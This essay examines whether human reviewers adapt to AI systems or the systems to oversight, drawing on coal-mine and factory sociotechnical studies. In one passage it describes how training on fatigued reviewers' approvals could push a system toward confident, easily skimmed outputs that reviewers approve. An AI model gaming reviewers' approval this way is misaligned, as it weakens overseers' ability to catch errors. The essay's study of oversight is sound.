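# Do human overseers adapt to AI systems, or do the systems adapt to oversight?

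## What it means for a reviewer to adapt to a machine

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person check, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. That person is called a reviewer, or overseer. Hospitals, software firms and public agencies rely on reviewers, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system rarer and less severe. Having a reviewer is not enough to achieve this, because a reviewer who approves everything cannot reduce harm.

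Reviewing is also a job that people do for months or years, and it changes them. A reviewer can keep exercising judgment or slip into a routine whose pace and terms the machine sets. The people who build and run the system can also change it to suit what a reviewer can manage. Researchers on industrial work have studied which of these happens and why for some seventy years, and AI now raises the same question about office work.

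An employee can ask an AI tool for a proposal on an unfamiliar subject and have a plausible 50-page report within half an hour. If the employee sends it to an expert colleague for a "sanity check", the expert needs hours to read it, remove the invented facts and rewrite the weak parts, and by then three more reports have arrived. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, say that the writer once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that the shares have since swapped. These figures are practitioners' estimates, drawn from a panel discussion and conversations with organisations. Some reviewers cope by letting some documents go unreviewed.

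### From output to consequence

The expert works at one point in a review pipeline, the arrangement that brings a system's outputs to reviewers. The pipeline includes the queue, the screen, the time allowed, the rules, the targets and the consequences. At each stage, either the person or the system can adapt to the other.

The pipeline starts with a decision about how much output to produce. At a large health system in New York City, an AI tool drafted replies to the messages that patients sent to 75 health professionals. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), it drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response. A tool that skipped those messages would have given clinicians less to look at. Review can also begin before the output is finished. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh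 (2026) studied AI agents, which take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out through other software. A person can step in before handing over the task, when the agent has a plan, while it is working, or at the end. A reviewer who steps in only at the end faces a long series of choices that the agent has already made.

Next comes the queue. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for substantive review as an inequality:

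V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the proper depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Twelve reports a week at four hours each require 48 hours of reading. If the expert has only 30, some reports must wait or go unread, each must get less than four hours, or fewer must arrive. If the reports keep coming and the deadline is fixed, reviewing becomes machine-paced work, in which equipment or a queue sets the speed and order instead of the worker. Naito presents the inequality as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

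The screen determines what information the reviewer has. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, the task of picking out a meaningful sign from background noise. Signs of trouble must be available in time, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. If the screen shows a polished report and an approve button, with no sources and no record of how the system produced the report, those signs are not available, however alert the reviewer is.

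When the reviewer then decides, approving takes one click, but rejecting may require an explanation, a delay and an argument with a colleague. Gaube and colleagues therefore ask whether the reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether intervening is feasible without too much burden. Passi and Singh similarly point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

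After the decision, the output affects a client or a patient, and an error that the reviewer missed may need fixing weeks later. The decision also leaves a record, which managers can count towards a target and developers can use to change the system.

### Two directions of adaptation

On the person's side, the plainest adaptation is to speed up and check less. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that this can be a rational response to a crowded queue. The reviewer in their mathematical model glances at each AI draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that probability exceeds a threshold:

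π* = θ / (κK)

Here θ is the value of a unit of reviewer time, given everything else that is waiting, κ measures how quickly reading turns up errors, and K is the loss if an error escapes. Congestion raises θ and with it the threshold. In one numerical example, risky drafts became more common while new work arrived at the same rate, and the threshold rose from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer would earlier have read a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, but now let it through unread. The model shows that scrutiny can fall just when the drafts get worse, even if reviewers are neither lazy nor gullible. Its parameters are illustrative, and it does not show how often real reviewers behave this way.

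Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequate checking, even when it is wrong, and it can affect a reviewer who has plenty of time. Approval fatigue is a separate problem, in which a reviewer's attention declines after many requests for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) links it to agents that keep stopping to ask their users for permission. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because hiring a second reviewer shortens a queue but gives neither reviewer a reason to doubt a fluent answer.

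People also learn which answers their workplace accepts. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the University of Oxford, described a hypothetical case on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. A hiring system comes with a fairness rule that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the other's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system proposes four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the reviewer flags the list. A supervisor replies that three and four are roughly the same. A reviewer who hears that a few times has good reason to stop flagging such lists, even though they break the written rule.

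The slowest change is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the task. Someone who no longer writes reports or code may gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes in them. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies partly on workers' own accounts and early experiments, so the general claim is stronger than the evidence. Reviewers also don't always defer to the machine. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in primary care, in which access to AI drafts increased the time physicians spent reading and the length of their replies, but didn't change the time they spent replying. In examples, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits to the rest.

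Saying that a system adapts is shorthand for designers, employers or a training process changing it. They can slow it to the speed of review. arXiv, the site where scientists post papers before publication, did something similar in 2026 when it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Naito argues for such limits because, if the load on reviewers grows by 30% a year, doubling their capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, whereas a cap limits the growth itself.

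Designers can also present the work in units that a person can judge. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting a coding agent finish a logical piece of work and then show all its changes together, so that the user can compare related actions without answering a series of separate prompts.

Finally, the system can change when reviewers object. The New York clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts overall, but use rose from 12% to 20% after staff refined the instructions to the AI tool. Gaube and colleagues include retraining and redesign, along with correcting a single output, among the interventions that oversight can lead to. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers trained a system on the approvals of tired reviewers, training would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because those are what tired people approve. The system would then be adapting to its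 reviewers while making their judgment worse. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how training works and do not document a case of it.

### Designing the machine and the job together

Whether reviewers adapt to AI systems or the systems adapt to oversight, the adaptation depends on choices about both the technology and the job. Sociotechnical researchers argue for joint optimisation, which means designing the two together instead of fixing the technology first and fitting people to it. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, trace this tradition to the Tavistock Institute in London, whose researchers studied British coal mines around 1950. A sociotechnical system is a workplace seen as tools and social organisation together, each shaping what the other can achieve. Eric Trist, one of the founders, called the relationship "a coupling of dissimilars which can only be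 jointly optimised". The design that works best overall will usually include parts that perform less well than they could separately. An office that wants sound reports might therefore do well to produce drafts more slowly than its software allows.

Two other ideas from this tradition apply to review. Responsible autonomy is a team's right and duty to regulate its own work on a whole task. Variance control at source means that the people who first notice a deviation correct it, instead of passing it on to inspectors or managers. Under this principle, the employee who ordered the 50-page report would check its facts before the expert saw it. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies using generative AI, suggests that employers have room to choose how they organize this work. Some of the new supervisory jobs consist of tedious checking and others of skilled troubleshooting,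 and the companies varied considerably in how they deployed the tools.

### Measuring genuine judgment

Genuine judgment is review that can change the outcome, which requires a reviewer who can detect errors, has the time and authority to act on them, and does so. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because the system may be right. The invented figures below each describe 1,000 outputs.

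| | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Correct, accepted | Override rate | Errors caught | Good outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 81 | 19 | 9 | 891 | 9% | 81% | 1% |
| Inattentive reviewer | 9 | 91 | 81 | 819 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Careful reviewer, better system | 8 | 2 | 10 | 980 | 1.8% | 80% | 1% |

The careful reviewer rejects 81 of the 100 wrong outputs and 9 of the 900 correct ones. That makes 90 overrides in 1,000, or 9%. The inattentive reviewer has the same override rate and catches 9 errors, which is what one would expect from rejecting 9% of the outputs at random. In the last row the system makes a tenth as many mistakes. The override rate drops to 1.8% although the reviewer is practically as sharp as before. In symbols, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors caught and f the share of good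 outputs wrongly rejected, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

and a single number on the left cannot reveal the three on the right.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since the AI was right in 75% of trials, they rejected about 39% of its wrong advice and about 28% of its correct advice. Their final answers were right in 61.8% to 66.9% of trials, depending on how detailed the advice was, whereas accepting all of the advice would have made them right in 75%. More detailed advice helped mainly by making participants follow the AI more often, and it did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

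Acceptance is also ambiguous because a reviewer who accepts a correct output may have deferred to the machine or reached the same answer alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) separates the two by recording each person's own answer before showing the AI's, and looking only at cases where they differ. Among these, over-reliance is the fraction of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the fraction of its right answers that they don't switch to. When people gave no first answer, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to estimate acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't.

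Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Employers can get around this by planting known errors or threats in the queue to measure whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues, who call these test items canaries, suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also watch for review times that shrink while approval rates hold steady, and for a falling override rate, though a better system can easily produce the same fall, as the last row of the table shows. They concede that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people aim at it. An easier alternative is to instruct reviewers and record that they were instructed. Laux objects that only a test afterwards can establish whether people use their instructions as intended.

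Some adaptation is sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A reviewer can meet that standard while accepting nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, too, a draft with a lower risk of error deserves less reading. The careful reviewer in the table let 19 errors through at first. If that person relaxed after the system improved and caught only half of the 10 remaining errors, 5 would get through, and the time saved could go to riskier work. But good performance also breeds complacency, which is why Passi and Singh think highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Naito also points out that where single mistakes do grave harm, the absolute number of failures is what counts. If the improved system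 produced twenty times as many outputs, the relaxed reviewer, still catching half of the errors, would let 100 through.

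## British coal mines: two ways of organising the same machinery

In 1949 coal was Britain's main source of power, but the newly nationalised industry was doing badly. Productivity was not keeping up with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, describes these conditions as the background to the Tavistock Institute's first mining studies. The researchers came to think that the way managers had divided the work around the new machines caused much of the trouble.

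Before mechanisation, miners dug coal by hand in small groups. Typically a hewer and his mate worked a short stretch of the coal face, and a third man or a boy took the coal away in tubs. Partners chose each other, made their own bargain with management and did the whole job, from loosening the coal to propping the roof and moving forward. They could slow down and set more props if the roof turned bad, and they had reason to prop it carefully because they would be working under it the next day. Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, called this "responsible autonomy" in their 1951 article "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting".

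The longwall method replaced the short stretches with one long face, which forty to fifty men worked over three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal with an electrical machine, scufflers cleared out the cut, and other men drilled the coal and blasted it loose. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal on to a conveyor belt while propping the roof. On the third shift, pullers moved the conveyor forward and stonemen extended the tunnels leading to the face, so that cutting could start again. The timetable for winding full tubs up the pit shaft determined when the men could fill. Machines set the pace of the work, and on a conventional longwall each man did only one part of it.

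### How faults passed from shift to shift

The groups on a longwall depended on one another but did not work together. If the fillers failed to clear the face, the pullers could not move the conveyor, and the cuttermen after them could not cut. By the time anyone found a fault, the men who caused it had usually gone home.

Management relied on supervisors to coordinate the cycle, but the men were strung out along a low, dark face, and no supervisor could watch all of them or be present for all three shifts. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about the 1951 article, describes how mines added layers of management because managers could no longer observe the whole operation. The extra managers could report faults or argue about them, but fixing them still took the cooperation of men who had no reason to care about the next shift's work. Trist recalled that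 supervision had become coercive.

Trist and Bamforth described four ways in which miners protected themselves. Some formed small cliques that helped their own members and left other men isolated. Others looked after themselves, guarding information and competing for the easier places on the face. Shifts blamed one another, which was safe because the accused were never there to answer. Men also took days off to compensate for the strain. Each of these made sense for the man who did it but made the cycle less reliable for everyone else, since an absent filler's coal still had to be cleared.

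The article is a close description with a psychological interpretation, and it has no measured comparison of one way of working with another. Accounts disagree about where the fieldwork took place. Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, a web summary under the article's own title, puts it in Durham, and others put it in Wales. Trist's recollection points to South Yorkshire. Bamforth revisited the colliery there where he had worked, told Trist about an unusual arrangement in a new seam called the Haighmoor, and took him to see it. The Durham research came later. Trist contrasts the new seam with conventional areas of the same pit, but he does not name the pit or say where they made all their observations of conventional longwalls. Arevalo (2023) asked a Sheffield local-history forum which pit it was. Another member suggested Elsecar,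 near Barnsley, but neither could find a primary source that named the pit.

The men in the Haighmoor seam had formed largely self-governing groups, swapped roles and shifts, and needed little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and productivity was high. The men told the researchers they had revived practices from before mechanisation and adapted them to the new equipment. The area's general manager had thought up the technical scheme, but the men proposed how to staff it.

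Better roof control had allowed the Haighmoor groups to work short faces, which arguably gave them an easier layout. The coal board maintained that such groups would never be feasible on the longwalls that most pits used. Answering these objections required comparing the two ways of organising work on a longwall.

### Two longwalls in Durham

The research team found two coal faces to compare in north-west Durham in the mid-1950s. Eric Trist, Gurth Higgin, Hugh Murray and Alec Pollock published the results in a 1963 book, *Organizational Choice*. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later revised two of its chapters as *Alternative Work Organizations*, which compares a conventional longwall with one that the miners had organised on what they called composite lines. The two faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and used the same cutting technology, similar haulage and the same roles. The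 conventional face had 38 men and the composite one had 41. Both were ordinary production faces that nobody had set up as an experiment.

On the conventional longwall, the men were divided into 14 groups, each responsible for one task in one place and paid from its own joint account, called a paynote. On the composite longwall, all 41 men belonged to one group and shared one paynote equally. They were multiskilled and decided among themselves who did which job on which shift. When a shift finished its own work, it went straight on to the next task in the cycle, a practice called task continuity. On average, a man on the composite longwall worked at 3.6 main tasks and with 5.5 different groups, compared with one task and one group on the conventional longwall.

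Trist and colleagues measured the results as follows.

| | Conventional longwall | Composite longwall |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle's own tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles running ahead | 0% | 22% |
| Average extra labour needed | 6% | none |
| Weeks before the face first lost a cut | 12 | over 65 weeks without a loss |
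| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% (78% allowing for poorer haulage) | 95% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Absence for sickness and other reasons | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| Absence after accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| All absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |

The figure in the first row explains most of the others. Extra work took up 32% of face time, and only 7 percentage points of that came from unavoidable causes. The other 25 were work that one group had made for another. Management paid the cuttermen by the yard, so they cut quickly and didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers, paid by the ton, set roof supports without much thought for the pullers who would have to remove them, and on average left 11% of the coal behind. The pullers spent 62% of their face time on extra work, much of it clearing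 the fillers' coal, and they left old supports in the path of the cutting machine.

A group could do its own task badly, and hardly anyone complained because management also paid the next group for the extra work this caused. Trist and colleagues called this "the institution of made work". A man on the conventional face trusted his workmates, or "marrows", but regarded the other 13 groups as rivals for the same budget. Open rivalry would have damaged the solidarity that the men needed against management. They avoided open conflict by making paid work for each other, and seem to have done so largely without noticing.

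On the composite longwall, the same carelessness would have cost the whole team money, because about 42% of possible earnings depended on output. A fixed minimum already covered the extra tasks. A man who filled this fortnight might be pulling the next, so he knew what problems a badly set prop would cause. When the cycle fell behind, the men worked faster or finished the crucial tasks and left the rest for later. On the conventional face, a group that finished early had to stop because the next task belonged to another group, so no cycle there ever ran ahead of schedule.

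The supervisors' work changed as well. The price list used to work out pay on the conventional face had 170 items. Deputies, the first-line supervisors, spent their days arguing over it and dealing with breakdowns. Their superiors kept moving men from haulage repairs to faces that were running late, and the neglected haulage then caused more interruptions and delayed more faces. On the composite face the list had seven items, and deputies could attend to safety and to supplies the face would need. The manager of that pit remarked, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." One of the three overmen above the deputies was no longer needed.

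The output figures need some unpicking. The composite men produced 51% more per shift, but they had a thicker seam and better haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency, and got 5.6 tons for the composite face and 4.5 for the conventional one. Dividing actual output by potential gives

5.3 / 5.6 ≈ 95% and 3.5 / 4.5 ≈ 78%

so the composite face did about 22% better relative to its potential. The 4.5 tons already excuses the conventional face for all of its haulage trouble. Without that allowance its score falls to 67% and the advantage rises to about 42%. Since the late cycles were themselves one reason for the poor haulage, the fair figure is probably somewhere between the two. More than half of the raw gap disappears under the stricter adjustment, and the adjustment rests on the researchers' own estimates of what each face could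 yield.

### Two composite teams side by side

Conventional and composite faces differ in many ways, so Trist and colleagues also studied two adjacent composite panels (longwall units) in one pit. The teams had the same equipment, haulage and pay agreement, and similar qualifications and experience. On No. 1 Panel, each man tended to keep to one main job and one workplace. On No. 2 Panel, the composite face in the table above, the men alternated every fortnight between filling and the pulling or stonework shifts, and moved freely between groups.

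The two teams together lost only 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles. No. 2 Panel consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal, but this came to only 20 or 30 tons a week. The panels differed more in the last five months, when conditions got worse. The coal grew thinner, the bands of stone in it grew thicker, and the time available at the face shrank. Management ordered a deeper cut to keep production up, and fillers had to handle 17.5 tons per shift. One-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel, mostly because of short sicknesses and minor accidents, but hardly changed on No. 2 Panel.

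A shift on No. 1 Panel that inherited unfinished work cleared all of it before going home, because the men refused to pass a delay on to their workmates. No. 2 Panel spread such work over two or three shifts. Its men had worked on all of those shifts and knew what each could reasonably take on. When the roof was bad, they kept the most experienced men in the crucial jobs, so they rotated jobs less freely when the work was hardest.

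This complicates the principle of variance control at source. No. 1 Panel followed the principle more closely, and its men took more days off as a result. Passing work on did harm on the conventional longwall because the next group had no say in it and the first group did not suffer the consequences. On No. 2 Panel, the next shift belonged to the same team and had agreed to the arrangement.

The comparison also helps to separate the effect of rotation from that of the rest of composite working. No. 1 Panel had the shared paynote, the task continuity and the right to allocate its own men, but little rotation, and its output was still within a few per cent of its neighbour's. The features both panels had therefore probably account for most of the advantage in output over the conventional longwall. Rotation seems to have mattered more for how the men coped with strain.

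### What the faces can and cannot prove

Trist and colleagues concede that one conventional and one composite face cannot show how either system typically performs. They expect the best conventional faces to outproduce the worst composite ones, but claim to have found "the direction, if not the magnitude" of the effect. Their claim seems about right for output, but the case for cause and effect is weaker than it suggests.

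The main difficulty with this comparison is that the groups were also paid differently. The conventional groups earned money from yards cut, tons filled and the extra work they left for one another, while the composite team earned more only if the whole cycle went well. Nobody compared a conventional division of jobs under a shared paynote with composite jobs under 14 separate paynotes, so a sceptic could say that Durham's miners simply responded to a better bonus. Comparing the two composite panels does not settle this, because both had the same pay agreement.

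Trist's account of another coalfield suggests that pay and job design supported each other. In the East Midlands an area manager, W. V. Sheppard, had introduced a form of continuous mining in which multiskilled groups of 20 to 25 carried out every operation within a single shift. All the men received the same day wage, and productivity and satisfaction were both high. The regional union then negotiated special pay for the operators of new equipment, and bonuses for other classes of worker followed. The groups lost their unity, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. Management support had also gone by then, so the case does not isolate the effect of pay. Still, it casts doubt on whether anyone could have copied the job design while keeping the old price list.

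Part of the gap in absence rates may reflect a difference between the pits. Face workers across the composite panels' pit were absent for an average of 12% of shifts, much closer to the composite team's 8.2% than to the neighbouring pit's 20%. The men on the composite panels had also chosen their own teams, and men who expect to get on with each other may take fewer days off under any system. The doubling of one-day absences on No. 1 Panel is better evidence about job design, since both teams in that comparison were self-selected and worked in the same pit.

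Managers had recommended the conventional face as typical. When the researchers first presented their results, the managers replied that it was a special case, near the end of its life and short of investment. Some months later, the team visited newer faces in the same seam and found fewer interruptions, but fillers there were still leaving coal behind.

### Why the coal board did not spread the method

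The method did not spread, even though it produced more coal with fewer supervisors and less absence. Trist described three refusals by the National Coal Board.

At the Haighmoor seam, the regional board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the new groups in the 1951 article. It said publicity would raise hopes that longwall pits could not meet. Trist thought its members feared losing power, because they were tightening managerial control to speed up mechanisation. In the East Midlands, a new regional chairman took Sheppard's scheme to be a trial of a coal-cutting machine. The project ended because another machine looked more promising. In Durham, the board did not dispute the results in Trist and Murray's 1958 report. But oil was displacing coal, the board was closing uneconomic pits, and it did not want to risk upsetting a delicate national agreement with the union on mechanised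 mining. The Durham miners' union sent the report to its national executive, and the institute never received a reply.

Murray later found in the archives that quite a few British pits had composite agreements dating from the mid-1950s. The people who signed them saw them as wage settlements, and nobody drew conclusions from them about how to organise work.

Trist explained the resistance partly through psychoanalysis, as an envious attack on other people's creation, but the episodes offer no way to check this. The explanation based on power fits the details better. At the composite pit, a number of deputies felt that their jobs had vanished, and negotiations between management and union took a year and might have collapsed without support from higher up. The contraction of the industry is also enough to explain the refusal of 1958, whatever anyone's motives were. Trist was the method's best-known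 advocate, and his account gives one side of the story.

He openly described a later failure at an American mine. In the 1970s the mine tried out a self-governing section, and both productivity and safety improved. When it set up a second section, experienced men withdrew their bids at the last moment, so some inexperienced recruits won places and received the top rate of pay. This split the union, and the attempt to extend the method to the whole mine failed for reasons that had little to do with hostile managers.

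These refusals show how much composite working depended on support from outside the coal face, including a pay agreement, a willing union and managers prepared to give up some control. Where that support ended, the groups could break up quickly, as they did in the East Midlands. None of the refusals shows that composite working was ineffective.

### From the coal face to the review queue

A reviewer of AI output is often in the position of the pullers, who had to deal with the coal the fillers left on the face. An employee who sends an expert an unchecked 50-page report has finished a task, as the fillers had, but has left the checking to the expert. Adding reviewers would resemble sending reinforcements to the conventional longwall, who got the cycle finished but did nothing about the reasons it ran late and took labour away from repairs. The composite remedy would be to have the people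 who generate drafts share responsibility for the finished work and take turns at reviewing.

The mines also suggest that workers can still use judgment when the pace is fixed. The composite team had no more control over the winding timetable than the conventional groups did, but it could decide which tasks to finish first, move men where they were needed and carry a delay over to another shift. A review team has similar freedom if it can choose which cases to read closely and leave some until the next day. A lone reviewer who must empty the queue by five o'clock is in a position closer to that of the men of No. 1 Panel, but has no teammates.

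The comparison does not extend to the AI system itself. Trist and colleagues limit their conclusion to work in which group members can exchange tasks, and a reviewer cannot swap places with an AI system. Fillers could change their habits once they shared a paynote with the pullers, but a language model has no earnings at stake and never has to take a turn at the reviewer's job. Any such incentive has to apply to the people who choose the system, decide how much it produces and ask it for drafts.

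Miners could also see their mistakes. Coal left on the face blocked the next man's way within hours, and the team lost money if nobody shifted it. A wrong output that a reviewer approves may not cause visible trouble for months, if at all, so a review team can't judge from the work alone how well it is doing.

The bonus on the two composite panels depended on the volume of coal extracted, which was easy to measure but didn't reflect how much stone was mixed in. As the seam deteriorated and time grew short, both teams kept the cycle going but sent up more and more stone with the coal. Much of the increase was due to geology, but Trist and colleagues also attributed it to the men having less time for the job. A self-governing team of reviewers with a joint bonus for cases closed would have a similar incentive to keep closing cases even as the quality of its reviews fell.

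## Factories and control rooms after the coal studies

Composite working had suited miners whom supervisors could hardly see. The Tavistock researchers still had to find out whether groups could run machinery as well in a factory, with managers close by.

They got a chance in India after the chairman of the Calico Mills, a large textile company in Ahmedabad, visited the institute in 1952. A. K. Rice went there as a consultant the following year. Rice's *Productivity and Social Organization* (1958, reissued in 2013) is the main account of the work.

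### The Ahmedabad looms

Calico had a shed of 224 automatic looms that produced much less than expected. Buchanan (1978) recounts in *The Information Processing Component of Job Design* that 29 people worked there in twelve jobs. Eight weavers watched for stoppages and mended broken threads, five battery fillers kept the looms supplied with bobbins, and three smash-hands cleared the worst tangles. Others fitted new warps (the lengthwise threads), oiled, carried or swept. Each job depended on the rest, but nobody belonged to a team. When several weavers wanted a smash-hand at once, it was unclear whose loom came first.

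Rice proposed "a group of workers for a group of looms". Seven people would run a block of 64 looms, four weaving and three fitting warps and doing maintenance. Managers planned to try this with one group on one shift. The works manager raised the idea with supervisors one evening, and by the next morning workers on the first shift had formed two groups on their own. The other shift formed two more the day after. Managers felt they had lost control, but they let the groups carry on.

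In the first days weavers ran to their looms, and men trotted across the shed with beams weighing over 200 pounds on their shoulders. It was more than 100°F outside, and the air inside was artificially humid. Rice measured efficiency as the crosswise threads the looms inserted in a shift, as a percentage of what they would have inserted without stopping. Hänsel, in *No Labour, No Meal*, a history of wages in the city's mills that draws on Rice's unpublished field notes, reports that efficiency was almost 100% in the first eleven days, partly because people from other sheds had joined in. But damage rose, and the groups neglected maintenance. The top supervisor took charge of one group for three days to find out what was wrong, and performance then recovered to above its old level. After 37 days the rest of the shed switched to groups at the workers' request.

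Accounts of the final result conflict. Buchanan writes that efficiency rose substantially in the 59-day trial and the share of sub-standard cloth fell. Hänsel reports damage of about 31% before March 1953 and 40% by June, and efficiency below the planned 80% towards the end of the records in November. Hänsel calls this machine damage, so it may not be the same measure as Buchanan's, and Rice warned that inspectors' prejudices affected comparisons of quality. S. K. Roy, an Indian management scholar, objected in 1969 that Rice had made too much of the early gains and too little of the slow growth afterwards. The early jump in efficiency is well documented, but these figures do not establish that it lasted or that the cloth improved.

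Rice next tried groups on 127 of the mill's ordinary looms, to see whether reorganisation would work without new machines. In March 1954 the workers told Gautam Sarabhai, of the family that owned the mill, that they were working much harder than in the ordinary shed but did not want to go back. Two months later there were pickets at the gates. Trist blames Communist agitators from other parts of India, and treats the groups' refusal to join them as a sign of the groups' commitment. According to Hänsel, Rice's own notes show that Calico workers helped start the protest. The mill later found it almost impossible to recruit people to the experimental shed, and closed its third shift.

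Rice's former assistant Eric Miller returned to the sheds in 1970. The ordinary sheds had drifted back to conventional working because training had lapsed and new middle managers knew little about the scheme. The automatic sheds had kept their groups and, by Trist's account, their high performance. Miller also heard complaints that middle-grade members did the same work as those on the grade above for less money, and he found that middle-grade members were almost never promoted.

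### Was it the groups or the money?

John Kelly argued in a 1978 article that pay and harder work explain many of the gains that sociotechnical researchers had attributed to group autonomy. In *Job redesign* (1979), he extended the argument to other schools of job design. In his view, most employees perform better because of pay, control, job cuts and better methods, but workers have to work harder and some lose their jobs.

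Ahmedabad fits this description rather well. A weaver on the ordinary looms averaged 66 rupees a month. A fully skilled member of an experimental group had a basic wage of 115 rupees and an average bonus of 32, more than twice as much in total. The new groups also needed 33 fewer workers. One man told Rice that he was "all for brotherhood, but not if I can get 2 pies more" elsewhere. A pie was a very small coin.

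Work also became more intense. Weavers used to mind each other's looms so that a man could go and eat. Rice replaced this with a shorter shift and three fixed breaks, in a group where one person's absence could disrupt everyone else. In the winding department, which prepared yarn for the looms, women told Rice that a flat wage frightened them because supervisors would then pressure them to work. Piece rates gave them some control over their speed. The weaving groups gained a say in how to divide the work but lost some of their control over its pace.

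Trist describes another success that is open to the same objection. In the early 1950s the Standard Motor Company in Coventry had 12,000 workers and only 70 foremen. In its car plant, workers formed 15 large gangs that decided who did which job and negotiated a bonus for finished output. The company paid much higher wages than its competitors and had lower unit costs. It also paid a large bonus, so nobody can say how much the gangs contributed on their own.

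Defenders of group working can reply that pay is part of the design, as the East Midlands mines suggested. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a bonus alone would have been enough, but it means that these studies cannot show what group working achieves at unchanged pay. It is harder to explain by pay how quickly Calico's workers formed their groups, although they may have expected to earn more. The two composite panels in Durham had the same pay agreement and almost the same output, but they differed in absence, which also suggests that pay is not the whole explanation.

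*Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (1986), by the University of Sheffield psychologists Wall, Kemp, Jackson and Clegg, was a stronger test because it had a comparison group and a long follow-up. The psychologists followed a British confectionery company for about two and a half years after it opened a new factory with self-governing groups, and compared those groups with shifts under ordinary supervision. Each self-governing group had eight to twelve people, who allocated jobs, ordered materials, arranged their own breaks, trained recruits and handled local production problems.

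People in the groups became more satisfied with the work itself and stayed that way, while their satisfaction with pay and conditions rose only temporarily. Wall and colleagues found no clear effect on motivation, commitment to the company, mental health or how well people worked, and dismissals went up. The company became more productive because it had fewer supervisors to pay, which fits one of Kelly's mechanisms, the elimination of jobs. But the lasting rise in satisfaction suggests that employees valued the autonomy for its own sake.

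### Giving operators control of faults

Performance may have stayed flat because making sweets gave the groups few difficult problems to solve. When a process runs predictably, workers have little use for extra freedom. Wall, Corbett, Martin, Clegg and Jackson tested this idea in 1990 in an electronics company with computer-controlled assembly machines.

The company had been using what the researchers called specialist control, in which operators loaded, watched and unloaded the machines and called an engineer when something went wrong. The new arrangement, operator control, was a very direct form of variance control at source. Operators received training and took over routine maintenance and many of the faults that engineers had dealt with.

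Downtime fell, chiefly on the machines most prone to unpredictable faults, and operators enjoyed the work more and felt less pressure. An operator who knows how to correct faults uses that knowledge several times a day on an erratic machine, and learns something from each fault, but seldom needs it on a steady one. The difference between machines also partly answers Kelly's objection, since extra effort should have reduced downtime on the steady machines too. The answer is only partial because those machines had less downtime to cut.

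Operators on the spot could have reduced downtime by repairing faults sooner or by preventing them. Total downtime is the number of stoppages multiplied by their average length, so the total alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose a machine stops 20 times a week for 15 minutes each, a total of five hours. The total drops to three hours if operators cut the average repair to nine minutes, or if they prevent eight of the stoppages and repair the rest no faster than before.

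In a 1991 paper, Jackson and Wall used data from the same kind of change to separate the effect of faster repairs from that of fault prevention. The number of stoppages fell, but their average length did not fall in the same way. Moving repairs closer to the machine would only have shortened the stoppages, so the operators had evidently learned what led to faults and begun to prevent them.

A reviewer of AI output does the equivalent of repair by correcting each bad draft. Prevention would mean noticing that drafts go wrong whenever a certain kind of document comes in, and having the authority to change the instructions or keep such documents out. A reviewer who may only approve or reject drafts cannot act on that knowledge.

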